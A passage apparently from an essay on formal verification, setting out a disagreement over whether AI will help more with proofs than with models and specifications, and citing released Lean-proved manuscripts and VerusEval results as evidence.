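The last disagreement is about whether AI will make the work easier in time. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but sees less evidence that it will help with models and specifications, which he considers harder. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up both kinds of work, with people still able to audit the result. Both were right to expect progress on proofs. In October 2026, as Kang and Kim describe, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an AI system, many with proofs in Lean. The record on specifications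 is weaker, since fewer than half of the accepted results in the VerusEval tests passed all the further checks. Those tests used short programs, whose intended behaviour is much easier to specify than the behaviour of people near a road.
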